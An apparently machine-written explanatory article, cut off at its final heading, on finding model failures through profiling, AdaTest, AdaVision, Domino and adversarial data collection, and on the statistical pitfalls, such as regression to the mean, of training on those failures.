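# Using a Model's Failures to Build Harder Tests and Choose Training Data

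## What a model's failures can and cannot show

Developers test language and vision models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and usually report the share a model gets right. Researchers can also sort the wrong answers by the ability each question calls for, or by the kind of mistake the model made, and then write harder tests or choose training data for the areas where the model did badly. In 2022 people did much of this work by hand, with a language model suggesting test items. By late 2026 some systems ran the whole cycle from testing to training and back with little human help.

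Training a model on its failures usually improves its performance on those failures. Whether it also improves performance on anything else is less clear, and harder to measure than it looks.

An average score is little help in deciding what to repair. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, by the capability each one tests. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the problems about calculating combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. If the two groups were the same size, the model would average 62.1% across them, the same as a model that scored 62.1% on each. A developer who saw only the averages could not tell which model needs trigonometry problems and which has no obvious gap.

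### From wrong answers to tests and training data

A failure case is a single test item on which a model gives a wrong or unacceptable answer. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that many failure cases share. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires the cases to have a common mechanism or cause, so that the failure mode describes how the model goes wrong as well as what the questions are about. For example, a hypothetical model that keeps treating degrees as radians would have one failure mode across geometry, physics and programming exercises.

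A skill is a named ability that a task requires, such as solving linear equations. Usually another language model names the skill each item requires. A weakness profile is a list of the skills or topics on which a model does poorly, based on its results on individual items. Grouping wrong answers by skill can give different groups than grouping them by failure mode. For example, ten wrong answers in trigonometry may come from one misunderstanding or from ten unrelated slips.

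The methods vary a good deal, but most of them follow roughly this procedure:

1. Run the model on a set of items, the profiling set, and record the result on each one.
2. Collect the failure cases, and keep the successes for comparison. Thirty failures in algebra could come from forty attempts or from four hundred.
3. Group the items by skill or by failure mode. People can do this, but more often a language model does it, or software that clusters items with similar descriptions.
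4. Write new test items for the weak groups, or select or write training data for them.
5. Measure again. After training, this means running the model on a held-out test set, whose items played no part in finding the weaknesses or in the training.

### Two ways to train on the result

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example questions with written answers. At each point in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's weights to make the token in the written answer more probable. The answers may come from people, software, or a stronger model. A stronger model used this way is called the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Because the data contain the answers, the method can use questions the student never solves. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) used it to teach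 a model with 4 billion parameters to predict what short computer programs print. The model wrote the programs itself, and an interpreter ran them to produce the correct outputs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no written solution. The model tries a problem, usually several times, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer. The training algorithm then makes the accepted attempts more probable, so the model needs some successes to learn from. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). The hardest failure cases can therefore be poor material for this kind of training, at least until the model can solve them occasionally.

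### A wrong answer does not prove a weak skill

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It will fail about 200 of them. If it tries those 200 again from scratch, it will get about 160 right without any training. A developer who trained the model on useless data between the two attempts, and then retested only the 200 failures, would see accuracy go from 0% to about 80%.

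The model has not improved. It would now miss about 160 of the 800 questions it got right the first time, and its total would still be 800. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time, because bad luck as well as real difficulty contributed to the first result.

Grouping questions helps because luck averages out over many questions, but small groups can still mislead. If the same 1,000 questions are sorted into 100 skills with ten questions each, an average of about three skills will show five or fewer correct answers, even though the model is equally good at all of them. A careless analyst would list those skills as weaknesses.

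The example assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, which is never true. At the other extreme, a model could also score 80% by answering 800 questions correctly every time and the other 200 never, and a second try would not fix any of its failures. A single run cannot distinguish the two cases, so *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested several models ten times each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was wrong all ten times on 906 questions, right all ten times on 524, and inconsistent on the remaining 570. Its average accuracy was 37%, so one run would yield about 1,260 failures, roughly 350 of them on questions the model sometimes gets right. Most of its failures were therefore stable, and a bit more than a quarter were partly luck. Even ten wrong answers in a row do not prove that the model will always fail a question, because a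 model with a 10% chance of answering correctly, no better than a blind guess among ten options, will get it wrong all ten times about 35% of the time.

The figure of 160 out of 200 illustrates the mechanism and should not be read as a forecast, because the proportions vary with the model and the questions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, retried 39 problems it had previously solved from a US mathematics competition and got 59% of them wrong. On 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written benchmark, it got 83% wrong the second time. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested a different kind of second try, in which small models were told their previous answer was incorrect and had to answer again. Their accuracy rose by only 2.45% on average.

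Even without random sampling, whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made 13 older models always choose the most probable token, then reworded questions without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across the rewordings. Models that missed a question often answered at least one rewording of it correctly, so some failures that look like missing knowledge are caused by the wording.

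A model can appear to fail because of flaws in the test or in how people judge its replies. Huang and colleagues warn that ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can be mistaken for model failures, especially when a language model writes the questions and nobody checks them. Zeng and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the results of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models, such as Alpaca 13B, on one group of requests. Many of those requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who took the low ranking as evidence of a weakness would have trained the model to stop refusing such requests.

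Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance failures, but it costs more money. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model giving different answers to the same question and noise from which questions were sampled. Averaging reduces the first kind but not the second, which depends on how many questions there are and how they were sampled. When two models answer the same questions, the first kind is usually larger.

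### Why the final test needs different questions

The profiling set and the held-out test set should be separate for two reasons. First, a model that trains on a question, or on a near copy, may memorise the answer without learning the skill. Second, regression to the mean inflates the result even if the model never trains on the test questions.

In Schröder's experiment, the original exam consisted of 889 programs whose output the model had failed to predict in four attempts. Under the final exam conditions, the model got 12 of them right. Schröder then trained it in four parallel runs that differed only in their random seed, and after one round the four versions got between 92 and 131 right. But on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, drawn without regard to what the model could do, the average score went from 8.3% to 8.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

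On the fresh exam, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on the programs the original model had missed and fell by 37 points on the programs it had answered correctly. The original model had missed far more programs than it had answered correctly, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. This explains the difference, because an exam made almost entirely of failures shows the rise and almost none of the fall. These changes occurred even though the exam involved no random choice of tokens and the original model gave identical results when Schröder tested it twice. Any change to a model's weights changes which borderline questions it answers correctly. When Schröder repeated a training run on the same data with a new seed, one of the resulting models correctly answered 87 questions that the other had missed and missed 57 that the other had answered correctly.

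The training did eventually work. The second and third rounds used more data and raised the score on the fresh exam to 13.8% and then 16.7%. The old exam overstated the gain from the first round, so a developer who had only that exam would have misjudged how much data the model needed.

As a precaution, researchers usually split a benchmark at random before anyone looks at the results. Zeng and colleagues used 4,000 MATH problems for profiling and 1,000 for testing. If the benchmark contains no near duplicates, a random split guards against the effects of memorising exact items and of selecting items the model failed by chance. But the two parts remain alike in style and subject, so a gain on the test problems may still come from familiarity with that type of problem. Zeng and colleagues note that, in their own comparison, a model trained directly on problems from the profiling set had an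 unfair advantage because those problems closely matched the test set.

Held-out sets also become less reliable when developers reuse them to guide training. Schröder chose each new training design after seeing how the previous one had done on the same 889 programs, so those programs gradually influenced the designs even though no model trained on them. That was the reason for drawing a new set. A model has overfitted to discovered failures when it improves on the failures developers found, or on similar items, without a matching gain elsewhere. Detecting this requires questions that weren't used to find failures or choose training designs, preferably including some of a different kind.

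### Two meanings of "adaptive testing"

The phrase "adaptive testing" covers two activities with different aims. In computerised adaptive testing, which comes from human examinations, a program picks questions from an existing bank to estimate ability with as few questions as possible. It relies on a statistical model of how ability and difficulty interact. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

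1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a says how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and questions near that point carry the most information. After each answer the program updates its estimate of θ, picks the most informative unused question, and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

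Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave an adaptive test to 38 language models, using a bank of 2,815 medical questions whose difficulty they knew from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The test used 37 questions per model on average, and its estimates of ability correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Choosing questions at random would also shorten the test, but in simulations it took 89 random questions to reach the precision that the adaptive test reached with 58. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, cautions that questions selected adaptively may not represent the whole benchmark, so the scores need correcting.

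A fixed bank can also lack questions that are hard enough for a strong model. OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25 on the full bank, where the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, and it answered 90% of its adaptively chosen questions correctly. Researchers have to find or write harder questions to learn where such a model fails.

Adaptive testing can also mean searching for failures, which is the meaning that matters for work on failures. Huang and colleagues describe a policy that chooses or generates each new test item based on which earlier items the model failed. This produces a collection of failures, and the share of items the model fails during the search depends as much on how well the search finds failures as on the model's ability. If the model fails 60% of the trigonometry questions in such a search, that doesn't mean it would fail 60% of trigonometry questions in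 general. The rule for keeping an item also affects what the collection shows. Schröder's procedure kept a program for training if the model predicted its output wrongly at least once in four tries. Under that rule, a program the model gets right nine times out of ten still has a 34% chance of being kept.

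## People and models searching for bugs together: AdaTest and AdaVision

Before 2022, finding failures in language models took a lot of human writing. CheckList, a testing method from 2020, relied on experts to think up sentence templates with blanks for software to fill. Dynabench, a website, had people type in sentences that might fool a model. Language models can write test sentences much faster, but many of their tests give the wrong expected answer. In AdaTest, the tool Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, a language model therefore proposes tests and a person decides which to keep. They borrowed the plan from software engineering, where programmers write tests, fix the bugs the tests expose, and test again.

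### How AdaTest finds failures

A test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about the output. The expectation can allow more than one answer. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, may call "I am a racial minority" positive or neutral, but not negative. AdaTest scores each result by how badly the model failed or how close it came to failing. In this example, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to "negative". Tests are grouped into folders by topic, and the user can divide a topic into subtopics.

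The user starts with a handful of tests in one topic, which the model may well pass. Then the search goes round in a loop:

1. The tool picks seven tests from the topic, favouring those with high failure scores, and asks GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to continue the list. It usually puts the highest scores at the end, where they influence GPT-3 most. Some random noise, and a penalty for tests that resemble each other, keep the list varied.
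2. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests, and the tool runs the target model on all of them.
3. The tool sorts the new tests by score. The user reads only the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them under a topic.
4. The tests that the user kept can go into the next prompt.

The user's main job is to weed out false failures. GPT-3 also proposed a test in which "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. A classifier that fails this test by labeling the sentence negative is correct. If the user didn't remove such tests, they would go into the next prompt and GPT-3 would write more like them.

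One user's search shows how the loop moves towards failures. The user wanted negative sentences that Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier would label positive. The classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. With later suggestions, the probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

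Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to test this classifier and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used here for autocompletion. Each person had eight minutes per task, using AdaTest for some tasks and CheckList for others. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In earlier CheckList tests on the same topics, the classifier had failed on only 4% of a set that included clearly positive sentences and 0% of negated ones. Many of the new failures depended on small differences in wording. For example, the classifier labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

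A second study involved 24 Americans with no background in programming or machine learning, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for political statements that the Perspective API, a toxicity filter for online comments, wrongly flagged. With AdaTest they found about ten times as many per minute as with an improved version of the Dynabench interface. They always used the Dynabench interface first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

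Who did the testing also mattered. Each participant wrote some statements from their own political perspective and some from the opposing one. When people who held those views checked the statements, they accepted the ones written from the participant's own perspective about twice as often.

### Repairing a model over several rounds

Creating new tests with AdaTest takes little effort, so the user can train the model on the old ones and replace them. After each round of fine-tuning, the user searches again for failures that remain and for new ones that the training caused.

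Fine-tuning a model to fix one bug often introduced new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration that it had labelled negative. The model then labelled almost everything about immigration neutral, including strongly worded statements such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", because it had learned to associate the topic with that label. A second round of tests that included negative statements corrected this.

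To measure the effect of repeated rounds, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to classify sentiment and, separately, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They evaluated both models on a fixed set of existing tests from CheckList, and a model failed a topic if it got more than 20% of the tests wrong. The sentiment model failed 11 of 39 topics, and the question model failed 22 of 53.

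For each task, they tried two ways of fixing the model on six of the topics it had failed. The first used 50 CheckList examples per topic. The second started from five examples and ran the AdaTest loop until new failures became hard to find, which took about three rounds for questions and four for sentiment. The loop produced an average of 42 tests per topic for questions and 56 for sentiment, so the two methods used similar amounts of data. Half of the training mixture came from the original training set, to keep the model from forgetting its earlier training.

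Training on the AdaTest data usually fixed the topics it covered and some others without breaking any, while training on the CheckList data often made the model fail topics it had previously passed. GPT-3's sentences were more varied than CheckList's templates, which may explain part of the difference. But training on tests from the first AdaTest round alone also tended to break topics, so much of the difference seems to come from the later rounds. For example, one CheckList topic teaches the model that asking how to become "more patient" is the same as asking how to become "less irritable". After training on it, the model also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent. No topic in the exam tested for exactly that mistake, and the user found it only by searching again.

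The exam consisted of CheckList topics, including the ones under repair, so data from other sources are a better test of whether the models improved in general. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Accuracy on it rose from 44.4% to 53.8% after training on AdaTest data for all six topics, and fell to 32.9% after training on CheckList data. The gain with AdaTest is large, but 53.8% is still a poor score on a yes-or-no question. On DynaSent, a difficult sentiment benchmark, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.0% with AdaTest and to 63.0% with CheckList. Accuracy on the original validation data fell by a point or less.

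Extra data without the search did not have the same effect. The AdaTest data contained about 250 examples, while thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that makes small changes to existing sentences, left accuracy on PAWS at 37.8%.

A team at a software company also tried AdaTest, on a model that picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already looked for bugs with CheckList and written training data with GPT-3 to fix them. Two members searched with AdaTest for an hour, and one then spent about three hours on repairs. Ribeiro and Lundberg compared the models on two new datasets from sources the team had not trained on. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the real tasks and raises fewer false alarms. On the first dataset, the model scored 51.4 originally, 65.6 with the GPT-3 data and 77.3 with the AdaTest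 data. On the second, the scores were 54.4, 66.0 and 76.5. The results come from one team and one model, but they are good evidence that the repairs carried over to text from new sources.

### More control for the user: AdaTest++

AdaTest gave users only indirect control over the search, because GPT-3 imitated the tests already in the folder. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended AdaTest into AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). In AdaTest++, users can ask for tests in their own words, see all their topics in a tree with counts of passes and failures, and mark a result "Not sure".

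The tool also offers five ready-made prompts, based on how six experienced researchers went about testing. One researcher noticed that a classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread other sentences that begin with good news and end with bad. One of the prompts lets a user check such a guess by requesting many sentences with the same structure.

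Six practitioners at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three on Microsoft's sentiment classifier and three on a question-answering system built on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute, covering 26 topics. Earlier AdaTest users had found between 0.6 and 2 per minute, but they had received a specific topic and tests to start from. None of the six used the original AdaTest for comparison, so the study doesn't measure how much the new features helped.

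The "Not sure" button was useful. Participants used it on about six tests each for the question-answering system. One of these tests wrongly stated that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. GPT-3 answered 32, and it's unclear whether the question called for that answer. Forcing participants to choose between pass and fail would have hidden the problem with the test.

### The same search with photographs: AdaVision

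Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to images in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*. Their tool, AdaVision, finds existing photographs instead of writing new sentences. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a picture's vector is close to the vector of a description that fits it.

1. The user describes a topic in words, such as "stop sign". The tool converts the words into a vector and retrieves the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text.
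2. The target model runs on these images. The user marks some of the results as pass, fail or off-topic.
3. The tool picks up to three of the marked images, preferring those on which the model was confidently wrong, and combines their vectors in random proportions. It then blends the result, v, with the topic's vector, t, to form a new query:

   q = [sin((1 − λ)ω) / sin ω] v + [sin(λω) / sin ω] t

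Here ω is the angle between v and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The query uses only the topic at λ = 1 and only the chosen images at λ = 0.
4. The tool retrieves images near the new query. Small classifiers, which train on the user's marks in less than a second, move likely failures to the top and off-topic images to the bottom.

Suppose a search for stop signs turns up two that the model misses because snow covers part of them. The next queries will be weighted towards snowy signs, and the user can rename the topic to match. Participants found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

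GPT-3 suggests topics, and the user decides which ones to explore. The tool first prompts GPT-3 to list, for example, unexpected places to see a stop sign. It then combines the answers with the topics that have produced the most failures so far and prompts GPT-3 for more.

Forty people with training in machine learning tried AdaVision on an image classifier, Google's object detector or a captioning model. Each spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another with a simple text search of the same images. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. A topic counted as a bug if it had eight or ten failures, depending on the task. Twenty-eight people found at least one bug with the full tool, compared with 16 using text search. Twelve people found two or more with the full tool, compared with one person using text search.

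The plain search lacked the blended queries, the automatic sorting and GPT-3's suggestions, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The blended queries do seem to help on their own. In a separate experiment, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images for each of 12 broad topics, and the blended queries found clearly more failures than the topic name alone.

### Domino and automatic clustering

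Developers can also look for patterns in the errors they already have. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, takes a set of labelled images and a model's predictions, and converts the images into vectors with CLIP or a similar model. It then assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups, and looks for the groups that best explain the data. The quantity it maximises is the sum, over all images, of the logarithm of

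Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where j is a group, z is the image's vector, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. The term for z draws similar images together. The terms for y and ŷ draw together images with the same kind of error, such as lemons that the model calls oranges. A larger γ gives the errors more weight relative to appearance. Finally, Domino describes each group with the phrase whose vector fits it best.

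Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which group of inputs a model handled badly. Domino found the group in 36% of these settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that such a tool may give developers a false sense of security, because the model may be failing on groups that the tool misses.

Gao and colleagues compared Domino with AdaVision on six categories (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle) from ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each method proposed five topics per category. The researchers then retrieved new images for each topic and measured how often ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, failed on them. It failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics, and on 8.6% and 7.3% for two versions of Domino that differed in how they wrote descriptions. It failed on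 1.3% of the images for plain requests such as "a photo of a banana".

These averages leave out the Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the category, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Those made up 62% of the descriptions from one version of Domino and 33% from the other.

Clusters can mislead because the algorithm chooses them for containing errors. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per category, and ViT-H/14 failed on about 11% of them, or roughly six per category. Domino divided each category into 25 candidate groups, averaging two images each, and kept five. In groups that small, a couple of unrelated failures can end up together, and a description will fit them even if it has nothing to do with why the model failed. One cluster was described as "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the model failed on only 10% of new images of that scene,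 another case of regression to the mean, this time for groups.

AdaVision's users could check a hunch on new images straight away and drop it if the model did well. The comparison also favored them because they searched five billion images, and the fresh test images came from the same collection through the same kind of CLIP search. Gao and colleagues did remove any test images that the users had already seen.

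Domino did better in an experiment by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), reported in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked where the model did badly. They counted an answer as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object overall. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups and 35% of the time with random errors. Domino probably had many more errors to work with in this experiment, because the model was smaller and the researchers had set aside three quarters of a large dataset for the search, and people wrote the descriptions.

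Even so, groups that looked convincing were no more reliable than the rest. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average of 61% for Domino and a similar algorithm. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out only the failures within a group. For example, a developer might see twenty snowy photographs that the model got wrong but none of the hundreds it got right.

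### Repairing the image classifier

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of AdaVision's 30 topics. They trained a second copy on 600 generic images of the same six categories, retrieved with phrases like "an image of a lemon". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Before training | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
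| Held-out images of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Images of the 30 topics, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 12 other difficult topics in the six categories | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| The six categories in five out-of-distribution datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

AdaVision's images raised accuracy on the 30 topics by 18.6 points, while generic images raised it by 9.9, so about half the gain did not depend on finding failures. On the five out-of-distribution datasets, generic images produced about two thirds of the gain. Any 600 web images of the same topics, such as bananas and brooms, would probably have helped, perhaps because they differ in style from ImageNet's photographs.

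The results are more favourable to AdaVision on the 12 other topics, which included lace sandals and curling brooms and had little to do with the topics in training. On these, the model gained 4.6 points from training on generic images and 13.7 from training on AdaVision's images. Gao and colleagues chose these topics because the model did badly on them, which could exaggerate both gains but gives neither set of images an obvious advantage. Training on failures seems to have helped with other failures in the same six categories, but the experiment does not show whether it would help with difficult images in the other 994 categories.

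The unchanged ImageNet score is limited evidence that the training did no harm. The classifier often mistook lemons next to a cup of tea for consommé, a clear soup. Training could teach it to recognise the lemons, or just to stop answering "consommé". Even if it could no longer recognise consommé at all, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, because consommé is one of 1,000 categories.

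For this reason, Gao and colleagues also tested 19 control topics chosen to expose such shortcuts. These included consommé itself, mops to pair with the broom topics, and kitchens with microwaves, because the model tended to predict "microwave" when a banana lay on a kitchen counter. Accuracy on the control topics was 91.3% before training and stayed within a percentage point of that afterwards.

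Control topics catch only the side effects that researchers think of in advance. AdaTest's repeated searches can find unexpected ones, as with "more British" and "less American", but they take more work and don't produce a score that is comparable across rounds. AdaVision's experiment used only control topics.

Gao and colleagues note that they repaired a few categories in one round, and that smaller models might forget more during training. CLIP and LAION-5B are less suitable for specialised images, such as medical scans. A "fail" mark is enough for repair only if the correct answer is already known. For a classifier, the correct answer is the name of the topic's object, but for a detector or captioning model, someone still has to draw the right box or write the right caption.

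### What replaced it

Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so the failure rates are of historical interest. People also do less of the searching now. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a move away from clustering errors and then naming the clusters. In the newer approach, a multimodal model first labels the images with attributes, and software then looks for combinations of attributes with high error rates, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes. *GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, has a language model propose reasons a vision model might fail, then tests each one statistically against the vision model's errors.

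Some researchers now train a model to do the searching. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach one model to ask questions about photographs that a second model would answer wrongly. The share of valid questions that the second model got wrong rose from 32% to 48%. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety, the share reached 67%, but the questions became repetitive, with many starting "How many". An AdaTest user would have switched to another topic at that point.

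In this newer work, people mostly check the results. *VLTest* and *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, two automatic methods from October 2026, use human judgements to check whether the failures are real or whether the altered images and questions still make sense. Jain and colleagues hired people to check Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model that scored their results. The people and the model agreed 80% of the time on whether a question was valid, and 75% on whether the target's answer was wrong.

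## Writing questions to fool a model: what training on them did

AdaTest's users chose failures from a language model's suggestions. A few years earlier, researchers had begun paying large numbers of people to write their own questions until a model got one wrong, a method called adversarial data collection. It produced thousands of failures at a time, enough to train models on and to compare with questions written in the ordinary way.

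The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, small language models that researchers fine-tuned for one task at a time. Current models are far stronger, but the comparisons between kinds of training data may still hold. Some researchers have studied the question again with newer models.

### How Adversarial NLI worked

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a statement. It decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. By 2019 the best models scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI, the standard datasets for this task. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected a harder one in three rounds. Each round went like this:

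1. A paid worker receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model might get wrong.
2. The model answers immediately, and the worker sees the probability it gave each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
3. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model, and a third settles disagreements.
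4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed failures as a test set. They train a new model on the rest of the data, including statements that did not fool the old one, and start the next round against the new model.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage implies this, but the model answered that it was neither implied nor contradicted.

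The models became harder to fool. In the first round, against BERT, 18% of the statements were confirmed failures. In the second and third, against RoBERTa models trained on the earlier rounds, 8% to 9% were. The workers' methods also changed. In a sample from the first round, 38% of the failures involved numbers or dates, compared with under 20% in the third. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that workers gradually settle on whatever the current model finds hard, and that a model trained on the first round should get better at numbers. But the third round also added news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia passages, which may explain some of the change.

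Nie and colleagues then replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on questions written to fool models rose from 45% to 73% in the first round, from 26% to 43% in the second, and from 27% to 42% in the third. Accuracy on the ordinary questions in SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point or less.

Some of the difficulty was specific to the model workers were trying to fool. When BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, RoBERTa led by 16 points on the first round, which was written to fool BERT. On the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa, it led by less than a point, although its lead on MNLI was about five points. For this reason, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) questions whether such tests allow fair comparisons between models.

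### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website, starting with natural language inference (NLI), question answering, sentiment and hate speech. Depending on the task, 33% to 44% of the examples collected were confirmed model failures.

The hate speech project gave some evidence of wider improvement. Trained analysts wrote examples over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each one. Its accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, rose substantially over the rounds, to 94%. However, the researchers did not compare this with training on an equal amount of ordinary data. The analysts had also written slightly altered versions of about half the later examples that changed the correct label, which may have helped as much as the focus on failures.

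Kiela and colleagues warned that text written to fool a model may be unlike anything people normally write. Workers may also concentrate on one weakness for so long that the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. They recommended mixing in ordinary data, testing on every round so far, and having workers write against several different models. Adversarial NLI examples also cost more, at about $1 each to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI.

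### Stronger opponents, less ordinary questions

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) tested whether training on such questions helps with ordinary ones. It used SQuAD, a benchmark in which the model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. Workers wrote questions to fool each of three models of increasing strength: BiDAF (an older neural network), BERT and RoBERTa.

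Two people may select slightly different words for the same answer, so the researchers scored answers by their overlap:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the worker's, and R is the share of words in the worker's answer that are also in the model's. If the worker selects "New York" and the model selects "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1, and F1 is 80%. The model won if its F1 was above 40%. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44% of the time.

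The researchers collected 10,000 training questions written to fool each model. They trained new copies of RoBERTa on each set, and on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives the average F1 in per cent. NaturalQuestions consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions |
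|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BiDAF raised its score on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9. Training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something more general than how to avoid BiDAF's mistakes.

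But the stronger the model that workers were trying to fool, the worse models trained on their questions did on ordinary SQuAD. On NaturalQuestions, models trained on questions that fooled BiDAF did better than models trained on ordinary SQuAD questions, while those trained on questions that fooled RoBERTa did slightly worse. The questions may have become less like the ones people normally ask, and they also became less reliable. For 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa, none of three other people gave the same answer as the writer. The researchers removed these questions from the test sets but did not check the training sets in the same way.

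Mixing the questions that had fooled RoBERTa with ordinary SQuAD questions avoided the loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions. Adding the 10,000 questions that had fooled it barely changed that score, to 86.5, but raised its score on similar questions from 26.7 to 45.9.

Bartolo and colleagues also measured how many of the failures were due to chance in training. By design, the original RoBERTa answered none of the test questions written against it exactly right. Copies trained on the same data with different random seeds got 16% of them exactly right, and for BERT the figure was 19%. Any gain from training on these failures should therefore be measured against the scores of the retrained copies.

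### Assigning the writers at random

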